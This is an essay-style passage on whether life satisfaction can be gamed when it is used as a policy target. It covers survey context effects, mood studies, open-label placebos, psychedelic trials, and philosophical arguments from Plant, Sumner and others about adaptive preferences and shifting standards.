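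Personality seems to matter less for satisfaction than for happiness. According to *The interplay of domain-and life satisfaction in predicting life events*, earlier research linked circumstances more closely to satisfaction and personality more closely to feelings. Estimates in *Satisfied with Life?* suggest that broad personality traits account for 15% to 18% of the differences in satisfaction. Circumstances could explain much of the rest, but so could measurement error.

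But if part of the effect of temperament is direct, something in the brain makes people judge their lives more favourably without improving those lives. A drug that copied it would raise satisfaction directly. People who are born content show that this is possible, but not that it would be easy. They also make the drug a less clear example of faking satisfaction, because a contented temperament may be good for the person who has it.

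### Asking about politics first

In 2008 Gallup found that Americans rated their lives lower if interviewers had first asked them about the president or how they planned to vote. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) confirmed this by comparing people randomly assigned to get the political questions with people who weren't. Asking whether the country was going in the right direction lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they thought it wasn't.

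Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) found the effect again in a sample of 4,500 people recruited online and in a nationally representative sample of 906. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), Gallup removed more than 80% of the effect by adding a question that brought people's attention back to their own lives, but only one of the three remedies that Stone and colleagues tried worked in their first sample, and none worked in the second.

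A government that wanted a higher score could therefore make sure that nobody asks about politics first. This would take almost no effort, but it could raise the score only once, because there is no second political question to remove. To raise the score further, the government would have to try something else, such as getting people to expect less.

The order of other questions seems to matter less than researchers once believed. In a famous experiment, the correlation between students' general happiness and how many dates they had been on in the last month was about zero when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first, according to a passage by Kahneman and colleagues in Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill*. But Lucas (2018) explains in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that later studies with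 more people have mostly found small differences. One reason may be that people who are unhappy about their love lives already have them in mind before a survey asks.

Scores can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the questions. Deaton (2011) found that Americans' ratings of their lives fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, when the stock market was near its lowest point, and had largely recovered by the end of 2010, while unemployment was still high. He concluded that such measures are better at tracking short-run anxiety than the state of the economy over several years. Most Americans had kept their jobs, so the average may have accurately reflected how they felt about their lives. But anyone who used it to decide whether the crisis was over would have stopped helping the unemployed too soon.

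### Does feeling good make people satisfied?

The most worrying way to raise satisfaction is to raise happiness. If people judge their lives by how they feel, anything that produces pleasure directly will also produce satisfaction, and the official can again meet the target by handing out pills.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore seemed to show in 1983 that people do this. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, they asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event, and in a second experiment they interviewed 84 people on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather. People in a better mood said they were much more satisfied with their lives. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew people's attention to what might have caused their mood, which seems to support the awareness claim.

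The main effect has also largely disappeared in larger studies, which weakens that support. Lucas describes nine attempts to repeat these experiments with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. On average, putting people in a good mood raised their satisfaction by about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of what the earlier studies had found. Those studies typically had about 11 people in each group. Their effects on satisfaction were often larger than the effects these methods usually have on mood, which makes little sense if the change in mood caused the change in satisfaction. Lucas and a colleague also looked at nearly a million Americans and found no sign that the weather affected how satisfied they were.

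Some of the best evidence that satisfaction is hard to fake is that a pleasant afternoon barely changes how people see their lives. A pill whose effects lasted an afternoon probably wouldn't change that much either.

People who generally feel good tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The Replication Index essay favours the explanation that people judge how their lives are going by remembering how they have felt, and tests it on combined data from about 30,000 people. Anxious, moody people were less satisfied, and their worse feelings could explain most of that link. But the data fitted Busseri and Erb's explanation, a single factor underlying both feelings and satisfaction, about equally well. A third possibility is that people judge their lives by their work and families, and that good work and families also happen to feel good. A year of pleasure from a pill would raise satisfaction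 only if people judge their lives by how they have felt.

In the example, the pill raises happiness at a cost of 1 per unit, while improving people's lives raises satisfaction at a cost of 4 per unit. If each unit of lasting pleasure adds half a unit of satisfaction, the pill raises satisfaction at a cost of 2 per unit, half the cost of improving lives. If each unit of pleasure adds a quarter of a unit, the two costs are equal. The argument for satisfaction depends on the pill costing 6 per unit of satisfaction, which requires each unit of pleasure to add no more than a sixth of a unit.

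Nobody knows how much a good mood by itself raises people's satisfaction with their lives. Finding out would mean keeping healthy people in a good mood for months by artificial means, without letting it affect their work or friendships, and then asking how satisfied they are. Successful treatment for depression comes closest, but people who recover also start seeing their friends again.

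## Can people stay satisfied once they know their satisfaction was arranged?

Suppose someone finds a pill that makes people satisfied with their lives, whether by lifting their mood or in some other way. According to the awareness claim, it will stop working on people who know about it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Satisfaction is a judgement that one's life is going well.
2. People make a judgement because of what they take to be reasons for thinking it true.
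3. Anyone who learns that a pill made them satisfied learns that their judgement did not come from such reasons.
4. So they stop making it.

Suppose the company that drugged its office coffee switches to a drug that makes its staff satisfied with their lives. Maya, who works there, used to rate her life 5 out of 10 and now rates it 8. Then a colleague shows her an invoice for the drug. If the argument is right, her rating should fall back to about 5.

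Step 4 doesn't quite follow, because a judgement can have a bad cause and still be true. Maya has a reason to reassess her life, and she might decide that it deserves an 8 and that she used to be too gloomy. This would help the case for satisfaction, because knowledge would remove only the satisfaction that her life doesn't support. But this reasoning assumes that she can think clearly about her life once she knows. If she is still drinking the coffee, it may well lead her to an 8 again.

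### Believing something because it would be useful

Philosophers have spent longer on a simpler version of the problem, which is whether people can decide what to believe. Someone offered £100 to raise their arm can do it, but someone offered £100 to believe that it is Tuesday when they know it is Friday can't, however much they want the money. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, sets aside roundabout methods such as hypnosis and asks why nobody can come to believe something just by deciding to.

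Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "Deciding to Believe" gives one well-known answer. Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth. If people could believe things at will, they could believe them whether or not they were true, and they would know this. So they could never hold a belief while fully aware that they had acquired it at will. Williams added that beliefs about the world have to come from the world in a regular way, through the senses, and that a state people could switch on at will would not come about that way.

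Bennett agrees that nobody can believe at will, but he doesn't think Williams has explained why. He imagines a community called Credam whose members can do it, but only with claims they already have some evidence for, and they immediately forget having done it. Each member knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, but he never knows this about a belief he holds now. Bennett also thinks most beliefs must come through the senses, which leaves room for a few that don't. He points out that Williams's arguments would rule out beliefs produced by hypnosis or brainwashing, which Williams thought were possible.

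Taking a pill is more like being hypnotized than like raising an arm, so gaming doesn't depend on whether people can believe at will. There may be an indirect route, as with Elster's by-product states. The awareness claim depends only on the part of Williams's argument about what happens afterwards, and Bennett's story fits that part well. When someone tells a Credamite that he willed himself into a belief, he either refuses to accept this or usually loses the belief. Occasionally he keeps it because he has since come across real evidence for it. Maya has similar options. But Credam is imaginary, so the story shows how the awareness claim could be true but doesn't show that real people would react this way.

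### Reasons of the wrong kind

*The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) gives a more direct account of why some reasons can't support a belief. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to believe that the butler did it, but that reason won't make you believe it, though hearing that the butler wanted revenge might.

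According to Hieronymi, a reason is something that bears on a question, and these two reasons bear on different questions. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he did it, and if you decide that he did, you thereby believe it. The mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did it. If you decide that it would be good, you have formed a belief about that belief, and you might then plan to acquire it by other means, such as hypnosis.

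Philosophers have since applied the distinction to many other attitudes, as Heuer describes in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, and it seems to fit satisfaction. If Maya's company paid a bonus to satisfied staff, she would have a reason to want to be satisfied with her life. Apart from the money, she would have no more reason to think her life was going well. Hieronymi adds that people are answerable for their beliefs, meaning that others can fairly ask why they hold them. If someone asks Maya why she thinks her life is going well, "because of the coffee" explains her judgement but doesn't support it.

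The comparison with the butler is imperfect because his guilt doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, whereas a life probably goes a little better if the person living it is satisfied, since being satisfied is pleasant. Hieronymi mentions an odd belief that works this way, "This very belief is good to have", because anything that makes it good to have also helps make it true. So satisfaction from a pill could partly support itself, and the woman who was very happy with her stimulator even though her symptoms had not improved may be an example. But it could hardly support a jump from 5 to 8 unless feeling satisfied is a large part of what makes a life good.

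People also choose the standards by which they judge their lives, whereas a butler's guilt doesn't depend on how strict anyone decides to be. Someone who is tired of being dissatisfied might knowingly lower their standards and judge their life satisfactory. Plant discusses whether that judgement would be sincere. If it is, knowing where it came from need not undermine it.

### The achievement pill

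One reader of Yudkowsky's essay expected that if a pill gave people a feeling of achievement, their minds would notice that the accomplishment was missing. The reader compared this with phantom limbs. On one theory, people feel pain in a missing arm because the brain detects an inconsistency and gets confused, and something similar might spoil the pill's effect. The reader allowed that the pill might turn people's attention elsewhere, but doubted it.

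People with phantom limbs know that the limb is missing and feel it anyway. Déjà vu is similar, in that you can know you have never been in a room before and still feel that you have. Learning that your satisfaction was arranged might likewise remove the belief that you have discovered something but leave the pleasant feeling. Someone who wanted only that feeling would have lost nothing, but someone who wanted to be satisfied with their career would be in a better mood and no more satisfied with it than before.

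The same discussion includes an everyday example of people correcting a false sense of achievement. They wake at night with an idea that seems brilliant, write it down, and realize it is nonsense when they read the note in the morning, once the feeling has gone. Checking whether your life is going well is harder, because you have to weigh up your work, friendships and health, and do it with the mind that the pill has affected.

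### Sumner's conditions

Sumner's theory of wellbeing asks whether people would still be satisfied if they knew more. Satisfaction that passes this test is informed, and if it is also autonomous, Sumner calls it authentic. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) explains that autonomy means people's values do not come from indoctrination, coercion or exploitation. Sumner wants the autonomy condition for cases such as a beggar without hope, who may say he is satisfied only because he has learned to expect almost nothing.

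A standard example, similar to that of the deceived partner, describes a businessman who thinks near the end of his life that he has everything he wanted. In fact his wife has cheated on him, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, and his business partner is embezzling from the firm. According to Sumner, if the businessman found out, he might decide that his happy years had been a farce, or he might say that these people cheated him but his life was great anyway. Sumner thinks that neither reaction is the correct one. So although his theory is close to the awareness claim, he doesn't predict that deceived people will stop being satisfied when they learn the truth. He says only that their informed verdict is the one that counts.

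Petersen objects that feelings based on false beliefs seem to count too. Suppose a man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, and you would not have been afraid if you had known that. Sumner's theory seems to imply that you were not badly off during some of the worst moments of your life. This is a serious problem for a theory of wellbeing, but it matters less to someone who only wants a target that is hard to game, since they could measure fear separately.

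Petersen's point about time is more awkward for them. Suppose the businessman learns the truth at 50 and decides that his forties were wasted. At 60 he knows the same facts, but his values have changed, and he decides that those years were good. Sumner does not say which judgment counts. If an official promised people satisfaction that would survive full knowledge, they could fairly ask how long it had to last.

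Other critics think Sumner leaves too much to the individual. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Tupa (2010), in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare*, argues that Sumner's reasoning supports a slightly different theory, and quotes him as saying that it is for people to decide how much being less than fully informed matters. If so, someone who had learned not to care about the truth would easily count as informed, and only the autonomy condition could rule them out. Badhwar, in *Happiness*, doubts that Sumner's conditions can do this, because they let even plainly inauthentic people count as authentic.

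Tupa also mentions a woman who is raped and never learns of it. She is surely worse off, but according to Sumner, things can make people worse off only by entering their experience. Asking what she would say if she knew gives a more sensible answer, but she can't give that answer because she doesn't know.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes a simpler test, under which preferences are authentic if they have no covert explanation. If we apply this to satisfaction, Maya's fails for as long as the company keeps its secret, while the satisfaction of someone who buys the same drug for themselves passes. The test identifies deception well, but it would let people openly game their own satisfaction.

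### Knowing that you have what you want

In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester argues that people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they want something, have it and are aware of having it. In one example, a writer living under a repressive regime has his manuscript smuggled abroad. Readers there love it, but the news never reaches him, and Forrester thinks the writer does not benefit. On this view, people who wrongly believe they have what they want don't benefit either, and get only "ersatz well-being".

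Forrester argues that if awareness made no difference, people should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are satisfied, yet it would be strange to take that deal. But forgetting would also take away the pleasure of knowing, so a hedonist would turn down the dollar too. Another possible explanation is that people also want to know that their desires are satisfied, so forgetting would leave that further desire unsatisfied. Forrester rejects this explanation, partly because it implies that someone with a satisfied desire they don't know about is moderately well off, when intuitively they get no benefit at all.

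If Forrester is right, a government that convinces people they have what they want, when they don't, has done nothing for them. But people can know that a desire is satisfied without knowing where the desire came from. The soul in Crisp's example, which an angel had made to long for an oyster's life, could be fully aware that it was getting what it wanted.

### Placebos that people know are placebos

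These arguments are mostly about how people ought to react to the truth, but medical trials give some evidence of how they do react. In an open-label placebo trial, researchers give people a pill or nasal spray with no active ingredient and tell them so. If placebos worked only on people who thought they were real treatments, these trials should find no effect.

*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. On average, people who knowingly took a placebo did better than those given none by 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was 0.47 in patients and 0.29 in people without a diagnosis. It was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes, but for objective outcomes such as physiological measurements and test performance it was only 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

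Individual trials mostly fit this pattern. *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging* reports that pain fell 0.61 points more on a 0-to-10 scale than under usual care, but that the difference was not reliable over the whole year of follow-up. Hartmann, Forkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Open-label placebo treatment does not enhance cognitive abilities in healthy volunteers*, gave the treatment for 21 days in a trial with 78 people and found no benefit. Schaefer, Kühnel and Enge (2024), in *Open-label placebos reduce weight in obesity*, report an effect on weight among 57 people, which would be an exception if it holds up in larger trials.

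The average of 0.35 may be too high. Participants know whether they got a placebo, so those who got nothing may report feeling worse out of disappointment. Fendel and colleagues judged only two of the 60 trials to be at low risk of bias. Most trials had fewer than 100 participants, and trials in people without a diagnosis lasted 5.5 days on average.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the awareness claim. In most of the trials, researchers encouraged participants to expect a benefit, for example by telling them that placebos are powerful and that the body responds to them automatically. Participants therefore knew the pill was inert but still had a reason to think it would help. Without such encouragement, the effect was 0.11 and could have been zero, though only eight comparisons lacked it, and their results did not differ clearly from the rest. Also, when a placebo eases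 someone's back pain, the relief is real, and learning what was in the pill gives them no reason to deny it.

The closest trial to this question is probably the one in Winkler, Hahn and Hermann (2023), *The impact of pharmaceutical form and simulated side effects*, which studied 177 highly stressed students for a week. Those who got open placebos had fewer depressive symptoms than those who got nothing, by 0.4 standard deviations, but no less stress or anxiety and no greater wellbeing. This is what one would expect if open placebos can change some feelings but not people's view of their lives, though a week is a short time to change that view.

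Everyone who took a placebo knew what it was, and their questionnaire answers improved while objective measurements barely changed. That gap is still worrying for anyone who uses a questionnaire as a target.

### Drug experiences that stay meaningful

Trials of psychedelic drugs are a better test, because researchers ask participants how an experience compares with the rest of their lives. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* describes a meditation retreat where participants took either psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, or a placebo. Four months later, 50% of the psilocybin group placed the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives, and 35% placed it among the top five. Most of the placebo group compared theirs to something that happens once a month, once a year or every five years.

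The effect can last longer than that. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* reports that ten of 14 people still placed their LSD experience in their top ten after a year. In *Psilocybin therapy for females with anorexia nervosa*, a trial without a placebo group, all the participants knew what they were taking. Three months later, eight out of ten placed the experience among their top five. The share was lower in *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, a survey of people who took psilocybin on their own initiative, outside a trial. About a third of the roughly 660 who answered after two to three months put the experience in their top ten.

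Unlike the drug-induced sense of discovery that one of Yudkowsky's readers described, the sense of meaning lasted for months after the drug wore off for many of these participants, even though they knew or could easily have guessed that a drug had started it. This seems to count against step 4.

One possible reply is that an experience can be meaningful whatever caused it, and that calling it meaningful is not the same as being satisfied with life. There is less evidence about satisfaction. *Meditating on psychedelics* found that people given DMT and harmine reported a greater increase in "well-being or life satisfaction" a month later than people given a placebo. *Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences in changing attitudes* covers 2,259 people who had a non-ordinary experience on a psychedelic and 933 who had one without drugs. Both groups rated the lasting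 change in their wellbeing or life satisfaction at 2.3 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. So people who knew a drug was involved did not discount the change. But those who dismissed their experience as a chemical trick may not have taken the survey.

A better reply is that these people probably don't think the drug faked anything. They may believe it showed them something true, or their lives may really have improved afterwards, for example because they made up with a sister. The results don't show whether that happened, so we can't tell how much of the change was gaming.

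Learning that their satisfaction came from a drug, then, probably undermines it only if people believe the drug discredits it. Maya would probably believe this, because her employer drugged her in secret and for its own benefit. If she had taken the same drug at a retreat, with a guide who told her that it helps people see their lives clearly, she might remember it as a turning point. The effect of knowing therefore depends partly on which explanation people accept for how they were made satisfied, and whoever arranged their satisfaction can often supply that explanation.

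### Do people take back a discredited judgement?

People may not fully give up a judgement even after they accept that it had a bad cause. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them made-up scores, and then told them the scores had nothing to do with their performance. Students given high scores still thought more highly of their own ability at the task than students given low scores did. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

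Schwarz and Clore's experiments seemed to show people correcting more clearly for the effect of mood on their reported satisfaction, but that effect has mostly failed to replicate. No experiment described here made people satisfied with their lives by a hidden method, told them about it and then asked again how satisfied they were. The best guess is that learning about the method would reduce their satisfaction without removing all of it, and that a good explanation of how it worked would reduce it more than a bare admission.

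### Forgetting, not finding out and not minding

Only an informed person can carry out the check that the awareness claim describes. Maya has to know about the drug, remember it when she judges her life, and care about it. Someone who wanted to keep her satisfied could interfere with any of these.

Bennett's Credamites rely on forgetting, but they can't will themselves to believe something that would force them to revise much of what they already believe. A similar limit may protect satisfaction. A lonely, unemployed man would have to forget or ignore a great deal to rate his life 9. But moving someone with an ordinary life from 6 to 7 would disturb very little, since most lives contain evidence for either number. Small increases across a whole population would therefore be the easiest to hide, and they would raise the average just as well as large increases for a few people.

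Keeping Maya from finding out is easier still, because nobody has to change her memory. Petersen suspects that many people pity the deceived businessman because they assume he would eventually find out, since most of us are not very good actors. That assumption is reasonable for a family but less reasonable for the coffee, where only a few people need to keep quiet. The victim may even help, like the businessman Petersen imagines who would rather not know because he doesn't want to risk losing his pleasant life. Satisfied people in general have less reason to investigate than dissatisfied people.

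The last escape works even on people who know and remember the whole arrangement. In *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, Cook describes Nick, a creationist studying biology at a small fundamentalist college. Nick wants a career in biology but doesn't want to spend it lying, so he decides to believe in evolution. He goes to Harvard, expecting that admired professors, social pressure and constant practice will change his mind. Six years later he accepts evolution and remembers exactly how he arranged it, but he now thinks his old standards of evidence were bad. Because the method changed his standards along with his belief, he has no reason to give the belief up.

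One might object that Nick also learned a lot of biology at Harvard, so he now has good reasons for his belief, much like a Credamite who has come across real evidence. Cook answers that the method would work equally well to turn an evolutionary biologist into a creationist. That seems plausible, since people sometimes reason their way into a sect and then pity their former selves.

An intervention that raises satisfaction could work like Nick's education. Suppose the drug not only raised Maya's rating to 8 but also convinced her that it doesn't matter where satisfaction comes from. She could then learn about the drug from the invoice and stay satisfied. Sumner would say that her satisfaction was not autonomous and did not count. But nothing would seem wrong to Maya, and her survey answer would look like anyone else's.

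### What awareness does to the price of gaming

In the earlier example, an official with a budget of 12 could raise satisfaction by 3 units by improving people's lives, or by 4 with a lever that cost 3 per unit. Now suppose that people who find out about the lever lose half the satisfaction it gave them. If everyone finds out, the lever yields only 2 units, and the official does better by improving lives. More generally:

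rise from the lever = 4 × (1 − share of people who find out × share of the effect they lose)

| Share who find out | Rise if they lose half the effect | Rise if they lose all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 3 |
| Half | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone | 2 | 0 |

Improving lives yields 3 units in every row. Even if people who found out lost all their gamed satisfaction, the official would still prefer the lever as long as fewer than a quarter of people found out. If they lost only half of it, improving lives would be the better choice only when more than half of people found out.

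If arranging satisfaction were cheap enough, it would raise satisfaction more than improving lives would, even if the public knew about it. At a cost of 1 per unit, the official could buy 12 units, and 6 would remain if awareness removed half of them. Improving lives would be the better choice only if awareness removed more than three quarters of the effect.

The official also has a reason to pay for secrecy. If spending 2 units of the budget guaranteed that nobody found out about the lever, the remaining 10 would buy 3.3 units of satisfaction at 3 each, still more than the 3 units from improving lives. Telling everyone about the lever would cost almost nothing, but it would lower the official's score.

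## Can people become more satisfied without their lives improving?

Maya's employer had to use a drug and keep a secret to make her more satisfied. She might have become more satisfied with the same life, without either, by lowering her standards. Feelings don't change this way. A man who decides that his toothache is unimportant will still be in pain. If standards are easy to change, satisfaction is easier to game than happiness, and the argument for preferring satisfaction as a target is backwards.

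### The philosopher who wanted to be king

In Plant's example, you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not, so you conclude that it could not be going worse. If wellbeing consists in satisfaction because each person is the authority on their own life, you really did go from the highest possible wellbeing to the lowest overnight, even though only your opinion changed. Plant calls this problem *whimsicality*.

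If the satisfaction theory is true, someone with a dull job and no friends could have the best possible life by deciding that these things don't matter. Plant adds that even people who doubt the theory should try this, in the spirit of Pascal's argument for betting on God, because it takes little effort and would immediately give them their best possible life if the theory is true. The same approach doesn't work if wellbeing consists of happiness, as hedonism holds, because although practising gratitude can make people somewhat happier, nobody becomes as happy as possible just by wishing to be.

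Plant is attacking a theory of wellbeing, so the lesson of his example for targets depends on whether one accepts that theory. People who accept it can't call the change of mind gaming, because on their view wellbeing has risen. They would also have to admit that a government could give everyone a perfect life by persuading them to be completely satisfied. People who reject the theory will say that only satisfaction has risen, so the example shows a form of gaming that takes very little effort.

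He traces the problem to a question adapted from Plato about whether your life is going well because you judge that it is, or you judge that it is because it's going well. Tall people should think they are tall because they are, and thinking so doesn't make them taller. Anyone who uses satisfaction as a sign of a good life has to treat it the same way, as a judgement that can be wrong.

### Wanting a dose and wanting a life

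Plant also argues that the satisfaction theory is really a desire theory. His argument relies on a case of Parfit's. Suppose I inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from now on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, though the desire will become painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have enough of the drug to prevent this.

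If wellbeing were the sum of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, an injection that made you an addict would greatly benefit you, as long as your cravings were satisfied every morning. You would have thousands of strong, satisfied desires against a weaker desire not to be an addict. But hardly anyone would want the injection. Parfit's remedy is to count only *global* desires, which are about a whole life or part of a life considered as a whole. On this view, your morning cravings don't count against your desire not to live as an addict.

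Plant thinks that this global desire theory and the satisfaction theory are the same, since both make people the authorities on their own wellbeing. A desire can be satisfied without the person knowing it, but Plant replies that this doesn't distinguish the theories, because each has versions that depend only on the person's state of mind and versions that also depend on the facts. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which it is enough to believe that you are getting what you want, and Sumner's satisfaction theory requires that the satisfied person not be misinformed.

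If Plant is right, it is hard to raise people's satisfaction by creating cravings and then feeding them. A company could get its customers hooked on a phone game and give them unlimited free turns. This would satisfy many desires, but customers looking back on the year might still think they had wasted it. That holds only while their view of a good year stays the same. If the company could persuade them that playing the game is what life is for, they would be satisfied with the same year.

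### Can people choose what to think of their lives?

One reply to Plant is that real people aren't whimsical. Plant doesn't accept this reply, because a theory of wellbeing has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too, just as hedonists have to address the experience machine even though nobody has built one. That is a fair requirement for a theory, but a target only has to work for people who exist, so the reply is good when we are choosing a target.

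A reader of Plant's 2020 draft went further and doubted that people can be whimsical even if they try. Plant had said that he had decided to judge that his life was going as well as possible. The reader accepted that Plant could say this but doubted that he could believe it. If people can't make themselves believe that Friday is Tuesday for £100, it is unclear why they could make themselves believe that their life is perfect for the sake of their wellbeing.

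Plant answered that the global theory is attractive because it lets people choose which desires count. Without that choice, Plant argued, becoming an addict would be good for you. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because your considered view of addiction can outrank your cravings even if you never chose that view. The reader conceded that someone could alter the relevant part of a person's brain from outside, but pointed out that the same is true of happiness.

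Defenders of the satisfaction theory could therefore require sincerity, so that a judgement counts only if the person really believes it. Plant raises two objections. First, someone might sincerely believe that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France, but believing this wouldn't make their life go well. Second, people can sincerely hold beliefs they don't want. Plant describes a man from a deeply religious family who absorbs the belief that homosexuality is immoral, turns out to be gay, and can't shake the belief off although he would like to. If his sincere belief determines how well his life is going, then it is going badly because of something he can't control, which undermines the claim that he is the authority on his own life. If what he would like to believe determines it instead, people could again judge their lives on a whim.

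This is a dilemma for the theory, but the example partly supports using satisfaction as a target. The man badly wants to judge his life more favourably and can't, so satisfaction must sometimes be hard to raise by an effort of will. The example also shows that satisfaction can be low for a bad reason, so raising his might do him good.

Another way to rule out whims is to restrict how people reach their judgements while leaving the content to them. They might have to avoid contradicting themselves, or meet Sumner's condition that their satisfaction be informed and their own. Plant allows that such rules may be consistent with people's authority over their own lives, but the rules don't exclude much. A well-informed, unmanipulated person can still decide that Paris is what counts. Haybron thinks even ardent subjectivists will see something wrong with a person who is pleased with life because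 three is a prime number. Plant can't see how subjectivists could explain what is wrong without telling people what to value.

People's wants would presumably be more stable if they knew all the facts and had time to think. But using those wants as the standard makes an idealised adviser the authority instead of the person. As John Rawls pointed out, such an adviser might also want nothing more than to count blades of grass.

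Plant makes a strong case against satisfaction as a theory of wellbeing, but a weaker one against it as a target, because few people could quickly change their whole idea of a good life. The bigger danger for a target is that people's standards may change slowly, without anyone deciding to change them.

### Sour grapes

Elster's book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Philosophers call desires that shrink to fit what is available *adaptive preferences*. The fox doesn't decide to stop wanting the grapes, and he doesn't notice why he stopped. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. He thinks people who do this tend to value what they have more, whereas the fox values what he can't get less. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, might end up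 equally satisfied whether he dwells on the faults of the women who turned him down or on the good points of the one who accepted him.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to enjoy small comforts and to want only what seems possible. Their satisfaction can then hide how badly off they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were not a privileged group. However, the survey asked about health, not life as a whole, and some widows may have felt ill but thought it wasn't their place to complain.

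In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem not to have felt angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Then they came to see their surroundings as dirty and unhealthy, and began to demand improvements, including clean water. A survey would probably have found their satisfaction falling at that point, which would have given an official trying to raise satisfaction a reason to cancel the programme.

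Outsiders can be too quick to attribute adaptive preferences to people. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses veiled women in Delhi who complained about the veil but also knew what they gained by wearing it. People in this position may be choosing the best of their bad options while still recognizing that better ones exist.

### Where people set the bar

Haybron thinks the problem affects comfortable people too. If satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, it depends on people's standards as well as on how they are doing. He imagines Rosa, who gets almost everything she wants but won't be satisfied until she has completed a long list. Juliet is satisfied even though she achieves few of her goals. Juliet would get the higher satisfaction score, but it is odd to think she is better off. Rosa might later lower her standards because she finds it unseemly to be so needy, and her score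 would then rise without any change in her life or priorities.

Plant finds it unclear what the problem is supposed to be. If Haybron means that people can only judge their lives as a pass or a fail, the evidence is against him. Between 96% and 99% of people answer satisfaction questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and different scores predict different behaviour, such as more dissatisfied workers being more likely to leave their jobs. If Haybron means that people can be satisfied with lives they think are going badly, then those people, Plant replies, would be judging their lives to be going well and badly at once. These answers seem right, but they don't deal with Juliet, who can give her life a precise and sincere 8 because she asks so little of it.

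Haybron adds that there is often no correct standard for how good a life must be to count as satisfactory. You may feel fortunate after thinking about Tiny Tim, the sick child in *A Christmas Carol*, and less so after thinking about George Clooney. A government could try to raise satisfaction by filling the television schedules with documentaries about the hardships of medieval life. One programme would probably do little, since a passing mood or an earlier survey question usually changes satisfaction only slightly. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of showing such programmes for twenty years.

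### Three reasons why a score might recover

Researchers asked a man in the early stages of chemotherapy whether he was limited in his hobbies. He said gardening had become very difficult, and answered "quite a bit". When they asked again four weeks later, he answered "a little". He could no longer garden at all and was reading instead.

He may have found that he liked reading, so that he really had lost less than he expected. He may have stopped expecting much from his spare time. Or he may have felt just as limited as before but come to use the words "a little" differently, now that he had a worse idea of what "a lot" could mean. The same three things can happen with life satisfaction:

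| What happens | The life | The person's judgement of it | The score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real adjustment | Improves | Rises | Rises |
| Lowered standard | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| Changed use of the scale | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

Health researchers often group these changes together as *response shift*, which *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes as a change in how patients calibrate, understand or rank what they value. Someone who wants to raise wellbeing should hope for real adjustment, whereas people are no better off if they only use the scale differently. Plant and the satisfaction theorists disagree about whether people are better off when they lower their standards.

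When people change how they use a scale, psychologists call it *scale norming*. The economist Steven Stillman and colleagues found a likely example among Tongans who had entered a lottery for visas to New Zealand. The winners who moved there typically earned more than before, but a few years later they placed themselves no higher than the losers did on a ladder running from the poorest people to the richest. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a point 0.75 rungs lower on average. They seem to have thought they had moved up, but on a ladder that now reached greater wealth. However, the ladder measured wealth rather than satisfaction, and the migrants may have misremembered their earlier position.

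Two studies also offer some evidence about satisfaction itself. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* draws on interviews with 100 people in Britain about how they chose their scores. Many never used the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what the points on it meant. In the other study, 1,328 people in Australia drew a line to show how their satisfaction had changed over ten years, and scored it for now and for ten years ago. About 14% drew lines that clearly disagreed with their scores. Some, for example, drew a steep climb but gave the same score twice. Carelessness could explain this, but faulty memory can't easily do so, since it should have affected both answers.

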